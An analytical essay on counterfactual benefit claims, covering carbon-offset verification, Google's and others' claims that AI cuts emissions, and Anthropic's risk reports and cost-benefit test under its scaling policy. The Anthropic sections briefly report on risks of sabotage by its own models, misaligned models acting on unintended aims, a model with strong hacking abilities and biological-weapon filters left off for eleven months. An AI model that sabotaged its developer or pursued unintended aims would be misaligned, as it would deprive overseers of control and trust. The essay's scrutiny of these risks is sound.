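Verifiers also have a reason to be lenient, because developers choose and pay them. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that this arrangement can't guarantee that credits are real. In a reply to critics, which REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*, they examined 95 Verra projects already known to have received too many credits and found that 21 of Verra's 33 approved verifiers had worked on at least one. Because they chose only projects known to be over-credited, their figures can't show how often verifiers fail, but the figures do show that the problem extends well beyond a few careless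 firms.

Verra responds that four firms handled most of the faulty validations. It adds that prosecutors have charged the former head of one cookstove company with fraud, and that verifiers shouldn't be blamed for the alleged fraud. As Verra points out, clients also pay for their own audits in finance and food safety. But a food inspector can test a sample of meat, while a verifier has to judge what would have happened to a forest without the offset project. Giles and Coglianese cite research showing that auditors favour their clients most when the work involves such subjective judgement.

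Unlike most customers who receive a defective product, the buyer of a worthless offset may have little reason to complain. The credit cancels a tonne of emissions in the buyer's accounts just as well as a real one, and it is often cheaper to produce. Registries have a conflict of interest too. Verra's fees, for example, rise with the number of credits.

Government oversight did little to help in the Clean Development Mechanism. According to a leaked diplomatic cable that Calel and colleagues quote, an official admitted that India's authority took the "project developer at his word" on additionality. Verifiers then endorsed practically every application that a host country had approved. The Executive Board had to rule on about five cases per working day and accepted more than 95% of them.

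### Repairs to the rules

The best evidence that crediting methods can be fixed comes from projects whose results are easy to measure. Probst and colleagues report that a cookstove method that meters stove or fuel use directly has the lowest risk of over-crediting among those studied. A newer CDM method for nitric acid factories, which emit the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide, probably awards fewer credits than the emission cuts justify. Registries can also exclude doubtful types of project. Verra and another registry, Gold Standard, have stopped accepting wind farms in most countries, although a newer registry still accepts them.

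Verra's new method for forests, VM0048, bases the forecast on average deforestation across a whole region. Independent data providers do the analysis, so developers can no longer choose a convenient reference area. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement but warn that the baseline is still a forecast. In regions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Governments may also be most eager to enrol when they expect deforestation to fall, which would bring back the selection problem at a larger scale. Verra said in July 2025 that no project had completed registration under VM0048, so there were no results to assess.

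Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after comparing each project with matched controls. Researchers have tested such comparisons on simulated landscapes, where they know the true rate of deforestation, and found them reliable. Some newer rules for planting and managing forests already use this approach. West and colleagues support such baselines but warn that some forests have no good match, a long project may outlast its controls, and someone could deliberately damage a control area to make the project look better.

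Registries could also issue fewer credits than the estimates suggest, to allow for error. To correct for the total over-crediting that Swinfield and colleagues found, registries would have to withhold about 91% of credits. A cut that large might cause projects that need the money to collapse, while projects that would have happened anyway could accept however few credits they were offered.

Forest programmes keep a reserve of credits in case fire or logging later releases the carbon. In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool* (2022), Badgley, Chay and colleagues judged that state's reserve far too small. Another study, cited by Probst and colleagues, found that 57 forestry projects had received 26.5% more credits than proper management of this risk would allow. Even a large enough reserve would cover only carbon that projects had stored and then lost, not credits for trees that were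 never in danger.

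## AI companies' claims to cut emissions

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, use a fast-growing amount of electricity, and fossil fuels still generate much of it. Some AI companies now claim avoided emissions for AI as a whole, saying it will help everyone else cut emissions by more than data centres add.

### The claim at its strongest

The best-known estimate comes from *AI and climate change*, part of an April 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and demand. It finds that existing uses of AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, or 4% of the world's current emissions from burning fuel. The savings would come from modest improvements to ordinary equipment. For example, software that adjusts heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy,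 and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient. The estimate excludes scientific breakthroughs that AI might bring, so it could be too low.

The 1,400 million tonnes would be four times the emissions of all data centres in the IEA's main projection for 2035, and three times their emissions if AI grows faster. Data centres also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, so the multiple would be even higher for AI's emissions alone.

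A 2025 paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues gives a much higher estimate, that AI could save 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035 in power, food and mobility alone. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate. Vahdat and his co-authors are Google executives, and they believe the environmental benefits of AI can "vastly outweigh" its costs. The two estimates differ partly because the IEA did not include farming, but the range from 1,400 to 5,400 million tonnes for the same year also depends heavily on the modellers' assumptions.

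Companies often mention only briefly the conditions that the IEA attaches to its figure. The figure describes a "Widespread Adoption Case", and the IEA warns that nothing now under way would ensure such adoption. Without better access to data, digital equipment and skilled staff, the total effect in 2035 "could be marginal". Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains and buses.

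The comparison therefore sets emissions that IEA expects against savings it considers possible. A year later, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put data-centre emissions in 2035 at around 350 million tonnes. AI would have to deliver only a quarter of the savings in the adoption scenario to cancel them, which makes the claim plausible. But the energy companies IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle to using AI, and less than half of the world's energy demand falls under policies that encourage AI use.

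### Where Google's "5 to 10%" came from

Google representatives said research showed that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, as much as the European Union emits in a year. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) traced the figure through its references to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Academic papers and *Fortune* magazine had also repeated the figure. Google used it again in April 2025, in policy proposals for the European Union.

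A consultant's clients are a poor sample of the world economy because companies that pay for advice on emissions probably have emissions they can cut and the money to do it. Similarly, the forest owners who enrolled in California's offset programme already had more carbon in their forests than average. The IEA's scenario assumes widespread adoption, yet its reduction is only about 4% of energy-related emissions, and comes five years later than in the consultant's estimate.

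### What makes up Google's 26 million tonnes

Google also claims savings that have already happened. According to Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025), five of its products "enabled" others to cut emissions by 26 million tonnes in 2024. Google lists its own emissions, 11.5 million tonnes, beside that figure "for context".

| Product | Claimed saving (million tonnes) | What Google compares it with |
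|---|---|---|
| Google Earth Pro, a mapping program | 15 | A world without the wind and solar plants that its users built |
| Nest thermostats | About 8 | The same homes without the average saving found in American and British studies |
| Fuel-efficient routing in Google Maps | 2.7 | The fuel that drivers would have used on the fastest route |
| Solar API, which maps the solar potential of roofs | 0.6 | A world without the rooftop panels |
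| Green Light, which retimes traffic lights | Small | Emissions at a sample of junctions before the change |

The figure for Earth Pro comes from Le Goff, and the one for Nest is what remains of Google's total for energy products.

More than half of the total therefore depends on one mapping program, Google Earth Pro. Google interviewed developers about how they used it, then counted all the solar and onshore wind plants that those developers had built since 2020. It estimated how much electricity the plants generated in 2024 and how much the rest of the grid would have emitted to produce it. Google does not describe subtracting plants that the developers would have built with other maps.

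This is a reasonable way to estimate what the plants avoided. To estimate what Earth Pro avoided, Google would need to know how many fewer plants developers would have built without it. If they would have built 95% of the same capacity using other software, Earth Pro's share would be 0.75 million tonnes instead of 15 million. The developers, the turbine makers and the buyers of the electricity could all claim the same savings. The word "enabled" lets a company count any outcome in which its product played a part, without saying how much difference the product made.

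The Solar API has the same problem on a smaller scale. Google counts buildings that received a solar permit shortly after someone looked them up with the tool. But people usually look up a roof because they are already considering solar panels, so the permit is weak evidence that the tool persuaded them.

Google estimates that solar panels installed with the help of its roof-mapping tool in 2024 will avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions over 25 years, about 6,000 times what the tool's computing emitted that year. Joshi objects that this appears to give the tool all the credit for the panels. Counting 25 years of savings is fair, because a roof needs mapping only once while the panels keep working, but the savings should be compared with what owners would have done without the tool. If every owner would have installed the same panels a year later anyway, the tool's contribution would be roughly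 one year's savings, or 0.24 million tonnes.

The other three baselines are more believable. Drivers who accept a fuel-efficient route would probably otherwise have taken the fastest one, because Google Maps would have suggested it, but Google has to predict how much fuel they would have used. The Nest estimate starts from studies of real homes, but Google applies their results to thermostats worldwide and assumes that owners turn on the energy-saving features. For Green Light, Google compared emissions at some junctions before and after engineers changed the traffic-light timing, then applied the average cut of just over 10% to every junction in the scheme. Smoother traffic might also attract more cars, as in the scooter example.

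Google acknowledges considerable uncertainty. It says outside partners reviewed and support its methods for Earth Pro and the Solar API, but that no independent third party verified the results.

The comparison with Google's own emissions depends on the total used. The 11.5 million tonne figure excludes emissions from some of the company's purchases. Le Goff puts Google's reported total at 15.2 million tonnes, or 23.4 million if electricity is counted at the local grids' actual emissions, ignoring clean-energy contracts. The claimed savings exceed all three totals, but without Earth Pro they come to 11 million tonnes, slightly less than the smallest.

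For 2025, Google raised its claimed emissions savings to 41 million tonnes, which Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) describes as roughly three times the company's own emissions. The new total covers nine products instead of five, including Waymo's self-driving cars, so the increase doesn't show that the original five saved more. Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record levels that year, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

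Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, also writes that the company avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in its own operations and supply chain through clean energy and more efficient hardware and software. Google's definition of these savings includes actions that it took "as part of normal operations". Efficient chips save Google a lot of money, so it would presumably have built many of them without any climate policy. The savings are measured against a hypothetical Google that grew just as fast using less efficient hardware, but such a company might not have grown as fast.

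### How much evidence the claims cite

Joshi also tested how well companies and institutions support such claims. He collected 154 statements that AI reduces emissions and recorded which type of AI each concerned and the strongest source it cited. Only 26% cited published academic research, 29% relied on corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing. The rest relied on news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers.

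Some of the citations were poor. The IEA said AI tools could avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction, but it cited a cost-estimating company's website that offered no primary evidence. It also said AI had cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5%, citing a maritime website with no named authors.

The 154 claims come from only eight sources, which Joshi chose for their prominence, so the results can't represent the whole industry. Four of the sources are Microsoft publications or the work of a Microsoft executive, two are chapters of the same IEA report, and the others are Stern's paper and Google's 2025 report. Joshi also defined climate claims broadly. He included Microsoft's statement that its Copilot assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, because the statement appeared under a heading about sustainability work.

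Joshi says in *NEW REPORT* that campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S., supported the study. These groups have an interest in a damning result, as Google does in a flattering one. Joshi published his data, so sceptics can check how he classified each claim.

Many of the uncited savings may be real, and a peer-reviewed paper about one office building may be weak evidence about offices worldwide. Joshi also counted claims without weighting them by size, so a minor example counts as much as a saving of millions of tonnes. He did not examine the models behind the IEA and Stern totals. His count is good evidence that the companies have not proved their case, but it can't support his stronger conclusion that a net climate benefit is "utterly implausible".

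### Crediting chatbots with the savings of older AI

Joshi's more important objection is that the claims use "AI" to cover different technologies. Of the 154 claims he examined, 150 involved what he calls traditional AI, such as software that forecasts wind or recognises roofs in photographs. Only four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, involved consumer generative AI, the general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images. He found no example of a consumer system that had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

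Yet generative AI accounts for most of AI's new electricity demand. Joshi cites scenarios by the energy-technology company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. He also cites David Rolnick, a researcher who co-founded the organisation Climate Change AI, as saying that we can use AI to help the climate without the energy-hungry kind.

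A project's benefit is the outcome with the project minus the outcome without it. Suppose a company whose thermostats already save 8 million tonnes of emissions a year wants to build a data centre for chatbots. The thermostats will save the same amount whether or not the company builds it, so their savings cancel out and add nothing to the case for building. Nest thermostats, for example, were saving energy in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT.

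Joshi's categories make the split look somewhat cleaner than it is. He classed narrow generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional, and did the same with 17 claims whose type was unclear. The two kinds of AI can also share chips, engineers and research. His sources date from 2025 or earlier, and general-purpose models are improving quickly. If such a model helped to design a better battery, the emissions saved would count in favour of deploying that model, but someone would still have to estimate when the battery would have been developed without it.

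In April 2026, two months after Joshi's report, Vahdat and other Google executives defended treating AI as a whole. They use "AI" to mean the "full stack" of models, chips and software, which they say Google develops together. They accept that a net benefit is not inherent in the technology and will take deliberate effort, but argue that some of the savings are already real.

AI companies' best evidence comes from aviation. Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts to plan routes that avoid contrails, the clouds that form behind aircraft and cause roughly 35% of aviation's warming effect. In a trial of 2,400 transatlantic flights, those that followed an avoidance plan formed contrails 62% less often than a control group. A trial like this is much stronger evidence than an interview with a developer. But the 62% applies only to flights that followed a plan. If one flight in ten did so,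 the reduction across all flights would be about 6%.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a programming system built on large language models, found a way to recover an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google says this allows it to complete more tasks with the same equipment, but this lowers emissions only if Google builds or runs fewer machines as a result.

The full-stack argument would be stronger if Google showed that its climate tools depend on its largest models. A shared chip design doesn't show this, because the tools and the models could run on the same kind of chip without the models contributing to the tools' climate benefits.

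### Emissions from faster growth

All these comparisons set the savings against data centres' emissions. John Sterman, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jennifer Turliuk, president of Koru Labs, argue that this omits the larger effect. AI may make the economy grow faster, and people with more money generally buy more things that take energy to make and use.

In *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), MIT Sloan summarises its results from En-ROADS, a climate simulator. AI's own electricity use adds only about 0.1°C of warming by 2100, because its emissions are small compared with those of transport, industry and farming. But if AI eventually raises world output by 25%, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Making AI four times more energy-efficient would barely help without new climate policies, partly because people would use cheaper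 AI more.

The 25% is an assumption in the researchers' model, set below the more optimistic projections. The result also depends on how much energy the extra output requires. The IEA expects AI-driven growth to happen mainly in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, which use relatively little energy. It estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. Well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy use by then, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. The extra energy demand could therefore offset anywhere from a third of the savings to more than all of them.

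Both analyses find that policy matters more than AI. Sterman and Turliuk think the world could still keep warming below 2°C with a carbon price and other strong measures, even if AI transforms the economy, so their result is not an argument against growth, which is a benefit in its own right. But it does mean that a developer who counts growth among AI's benefits should also count the resulting emissions. Google's 2025 report presents AI as a central driver of future growth and describes energy use and growth as causally linked, but its figure of 26 million tonnes does not subtract these emissions.

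Sterman also objects to the timing. Data centres emit now, while a new technology has to pass from the laboratory to a pilot plant and then find investors before it cuts emissions. Suppose AI adds 300 million tonnes of emissions a year for ten years and then saves 300 million a year for the next ten. The totals cancel, but the planet is warmer in the meantime, and the later savings won't restore the crops and homes people lost.

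### The comparison with carbon offsets

James Temple, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, has compared the AI industry's climate promises to carbon offsets. In both cases, a company points to reductions elsewhere, measured against a hypothetical baseline, while its own emissions continue. Google's executives write that AI could "offset the environmental costs associated with AI". The credit for Earth Pro has the same weakness as the credits for India's wind farms, which is that developers might have built the turbines anyway.

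Unlike the buyer of an offset, Google doesn't subtract its 26 million tonnes from its own emissions. It prints the two totals side by side, which encourages readers to subtract one from the other, but they can still see what Google emitted. The possible gain is also larger than that from a genuine offset, which can at best cancel the tonne it covers. In the IEA's scenario, the savings are several times what data centres emit.

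AI companies could also test their claims far better than most offset sellers can. For example, Google could stop suggesting fuel-efficient routes to a random sample of drivers for a month and compare their fuel use with that of other drivers. It could similarly withhold its Solar API in some towns and compare the number of solar permits there with the number in other towns.

The forecasts for 2030 and 2035 are harder to check than carbon offsets. Researchers could audit offset credits because sellers have to name the project behind them. The claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% isn't tied to specific projects, so there will be no list of sites to check in 2030.

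## Anthropic's risk reports and its cost-benefit test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, formally considers benefits when deciding whether to keep developing and releasing AI. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) notes that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic is easier to criticise than its rivals partly because it publishes this reasoning.

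### From a fixed limit to a comparison

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy set capability thresholds that triggered required protections. For example, once a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and theft to a specified standard. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

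In this process, Anthropic weighed benefits against risks only once, when it wrote the standards. After that, a model without the protections would fail them no matter how many diseases it might help cure.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains why. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The company that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that reaching a threshold triggered such expensive measures that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

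Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote would have let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still think that dropping the promise makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic describes the risk as too high and then defends going ahead will attract much less attention.

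A fixed limit now applies only when Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Benefits therefore count most when competitors are close.

### What the policy requires

The policy's only rule on benefits is one sentence requiring Anthropic to explain whether, and why, it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified. For the risks, Anthropic must describe how each catastrophe might happen, give test results for each model, discuss how well its safeguards work and assess the danger that remains. The policy sets no comparable standard of evidence for benefits, and it doesn't specify a unit or a baseline for measuring them.

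Anthropic must analyze benefits more fully if it has concluded that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it is defending its decision to proceed partly on the grounds of marginal risk. It then has to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out "the benefits, if any" of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier. It may count its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. Finally, it must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

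Anthropic's specialists draft each report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

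The policy ties these extra requirements to marginal risk, which leaves a gap. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a new model carried a substantial risk of catastrophe, made no argument about its rivals, and claimed that the medical advances it expected were worth the danger. The policy would not require the fuller analysis of benefits, even though the case rested entirely on them, and two executives could approve the report without the board.

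Another gap arises because Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but it doesn't have to publish anything about its benefits.

Outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. The report must cover a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that readers can't properly judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to assess four things:

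- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are
- whether they disagree with any of its key claims
- how Anthropic could reduce the risks further

Anthropic also asks reviewers to judge its redactions, but it does not list benefits among the things they should assess. A reviewer could still challenge the cost-benefit conclusion as a key claim, and Anthropic promises not to restrict what reviewers publish, apart from confidential information. But it selects reviewers for their expertise in testing AI for dangerous abilities and tendencies, which would not help them much with a forecast about drug discovery or education.

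### The benefits Anthropic listed in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. About four of its roughly 100 pages concern benefits. Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage by its own models, research automated by AI, and help with known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The benefits therefore had little to outweigh, and Anthropic wrote that the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if the risks grew.

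Anthropic counts only what it calls "differential" impacts, meaning those beyond what the AI industry as a whole would produce. This additionality test is stricter than the one Google applied to Earth Pro. If a doctor could get the same help from any leading model, Anthropic shouldn't count that help as a benefit. The rule excludes most of the cures and economic growth that developers usually promise.

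Three kinds of benefit remain. Anthropic can put extra effort into especially valuable uses of AI, such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It can develop safety practices, make them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and share them with other developers and regulators. It can also inform the public and policymakers about what AI can do and how it might go wrong.

The report supports these claims with 13 examples. Some describe several activities, so the table below sorts each example by its strongest evidence. An input is something Anthropic did, usage means other people adopted it, and an outcome is what changed as a result.

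| Strongest evidence | Number of examples | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 | Discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations; a team that supports socially useful customers; published safety research |
| Usage | 3 | More than 10,000 scientists using its research connectors in 28 days; widespread use of its methods for making models behave as intended; similar work elsewhere inspired by Clio, its tool for studying how people use AI |
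| An event that Anthropic supported | 1 | California's adoption of SB 53, a law on advanced AI |
| Measured outcome | 0 | None |

The figure for scientists is the most specific, but it is only a count of users. The connectors link Claude to scientific literature and tools, and Anthropic believes its wider work in this area is helping Claude make significant contributions to genomics. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much longer the same research would have taken with another company's model. It could find out by giving new connectors to half of the laboratories that ask for them and comparing how quickly the two groups finish similar analyses.

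The passage of SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is an outcome in a limited sense. But legislators wrote the law and other groups campaigned for it, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much its support mattered.

The report lists Anthropic's early adoption of a responsible scaling policy as a benefit, and better evidence for this claim comes from outside the report. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which they say served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This influence can also do harm. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic should accept some of the blame if that happens, since it takes credit when rivals copy its stricter rules.

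Anthropic says its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", but it counts a narrower range of costs than benefits. The report covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Other work at the company deals with harms such as suicide and the encouragement of users' delusions. The benefits have no minimum size and include cheaper subscriptions for charities. A test of whether Anthropic is good for society would have to weigh those subscriptions against the non-catastrophic harms too.

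### Whether safety work at the frontier is a benefit

Two of Anthropic's three kinds of benefit come from making AI less dangerous. Anthropic helps create that danger, so it is debatable whether reducing it is a benefit or only partly offsets Anthropic's own contribution to it.

Some of the benefit is already counted on the risk side of the comparison. Anthropic uses filters to block requests for help with biological weapons, and these filters are one reason it rates that risk as very low. Its list of benefits includes the same filters, and counting them in both places would credit one protection twice. The filters produce a separate benefit only if other developers adopt them and their models become safer as a result.

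Anthropic answers that much of this work needs a company at the frontier. A research institute can invent a safeguard, but Anthropic argues that only a developer under commercial pressure can find out whether a company could use it and stay competitive. Outsiders "would simply be theorizing". Anthropic also argues that rivals and regulators are more likely to accept a practice that a successful company already follows. It adds that working with some of the world's most capable models gives its warnings credibility they would otherwise lack, and that these warnings can help even if no rival copies its practices.

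This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much Anthropic speeds up other developers. Suppose, using invented figures, that competition from Anthropic makes them move faster, which raises the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points, while the safety methods they learn from Anthropic lower it by two. Anthropic could truthfully list the two-point reduction as a benefit, but the chance of a catastrophe would still be one point higher than if the company had never joined the race. If the competition had added only one point, the chance would be one point lower.

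Anthropic discusses this effect just before the benefits. It accepts that it may help rivals build powerful systems sooner, without matching safeguards, and describes several ways this could happen. Rivals can train their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic prohibits and tries to prevent. They can also learn from leaks, or study Anthropic's products to work out how to improve their own. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry and encourages the production of more computer chips.

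Anthropic doesn't think it's obvious that faster progress makes AI more dangerous overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study moderately capable systems, improve safeguards and write regulations. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Advanced AI may arrive while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And if it arrives before chips become extremely plentiful, its later progress may be less sudden. Anthropic calls these effects "inherently difficult to quantify" and treats them as a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings.

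The uncertainty affects the benefits at least as much as the ratings. In the invented example, changing only the acceleration effect, from three points to one, turned a net harm into a net benefit. Anthropic does not estimate this effect but still concludes that its work passes the test.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the arguments for acceleration entirely unconvincing. He thinks the strong default assumption should be that acceleration makes AI riskier, even if it also brings benefits sooner. Yet he believes that Anthropic does more good than harm. He thinks the real case for a careful company at the frontier is that it might reach the most powerful systems first, with the money to do the necessary safety research and a say in others' decisions. He points out that this is a reason for Anthropic to move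 fast relative to its rivals, but not for the whole industry to speed up.

Anthropic concludes, in modest terms, that its development and deployment to date pass the test because they keep the company in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities". The benefit that ultimately justifies the risk is therefore the opportunity to do good later, which is a form of advance credit. Anthropic could claim this benefit for almost any release, because nearly every successful product helps it stay at the frontier. It says it would not preserve its position "at all costs", but it doesn't say what cost would be too high.

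The test also compares everything Anthropic does with the loss of its place at the frontier, but few actual decisions are that drastic. Anthropic could delay a model by two months, or offer it to fewer customers, and probably remain a leading company. Most of the listed benefits would still come after a delay, so they can't justify the extra risk of releasing the model earlier.

### What outsiders checked

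METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed only the February report's section on automated research. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not replace the company's researchers and therefore posed very little risk of setting off uncontrolled technical progress.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed the limits of its ability. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it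 replaced researchers. METR accepted the low rating largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

METR's review was useful because it showed that a plausible conclusion rested on weak evidence. The review did not cover the benefits section, which rests on less evidence than the survey provided.

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, but write in a personal capacity. They disliked version 3 at first and became more favourable as they studied it. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not fulfil, and they valued the openness of the new reports. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so that it is "grading its own homework".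 Anthropic responds that no well-established organisations yet exist to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them.

Mowshowitz accepts that people always end up weighing risks against benefits, but he fears that a formal determination is "another step towards in practice not letting risks stop you". He also asks who decides whether an argument for safety is strong enough. Anthropic usually decides this for itself, and he would trust some of its competitors even less with the same freedom.

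### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models, which act on aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company had also built an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and the company was not broadly slowing development.

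Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. The company said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though it did not believe the pace had doubled. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this kind of partial acceleration in the February report.

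Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test. The February version did not indicate how much risk the benefits could justify, so readers cannot tell whether the higher rating in August brought the company close to failing the test or made almost no difference.

The list of benefits had changed more than the verdict. Mowshowitz summarises the new list in eleven items in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The first is Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic limited access to a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations, which could use it for defence. Others include Anthropic's refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for AI safety laws, its safeguards, and its openness about risks. The last is work on especially beneficial uses of AI, which was first on the list in February.

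Most of these items describe restraint or safety work. Restraint can be valuable, but it counts as a benefit only if something worse would have happened without it. If Anthropic refuses to help a customer with surveillance and a rival provides the same service, the surveillance still happens. Anthropic would need to show that its refusal stopped or delayed the project, or made other companies more willing to refuse.

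A reader discussing the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* quotes a passage on jobs that resembles the February examples. In it, Anthropic lists its public warnings about job disruption, its economics research team, its published data on how people use AI, and a guide to possible policies. These are all inputs, and the passage doesn't mention any worker who kept a job or any government that changed a policy because of them.

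In the report, Anthropic listed its safeguards as a benefit, but it also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models while the biological-weapon filters were off. The lapse lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz praises the company for revealing this and other embarrassing failures that it could have kept private. Such disclosures help outsiders judge the risk, so Anthropic can fairly count its openness as a benefit.

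Mowshowitz is less impressed by the cost-benefit conclusion. "They would think that," he writes, adding that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about it. He sees some merit in several of the claimed benefits and can see both sides of the argument, but thinks much depends on how the company behaves in future. He notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

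### Project Glasswing

Glasswing is the easiest of these benefits to measure, because people can count the software flaws that the AI finds and how many of them are repaired. The project began in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a new model called Mythos to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, to look for weaknesses in their own products. Anthropic warned that the model might otherwise help attackers before software makers had tested their defences. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

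According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws during internal testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But users are protected from a flaw only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

A count of discoveries can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has reported 5,000 flaws to the software's maintainers, who have repaired 200 so far. Counting every reported flaw as a benefit would give a total 25 times as large as counting only the repairs.

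Slow repairs wouldn't show that such a project had failed. A developer can't repair other companies' software itself, and maintainers need time to confirm a flaw, write a fix and test it. Repairs to many of the remaining 4,800 flaws could therefore still bring benefits later. A simple count also gives every flaw equal weight, although one serious weakness in a popular browser could matter more than hundreds of minor ones. Companies that use the model to fix their own products may also not publish every repair.

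Anthropic justifies Glasswing as a way to give defenders a head start. In IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*, the company predicts that AI's abilities will advance substantially within months and says Glasswing is necessary "for cyber defenders to come out ahead". If that is right, finding flaws early is valuable even when repairs are slow, because maintainers can start work before attackers have similar tools.

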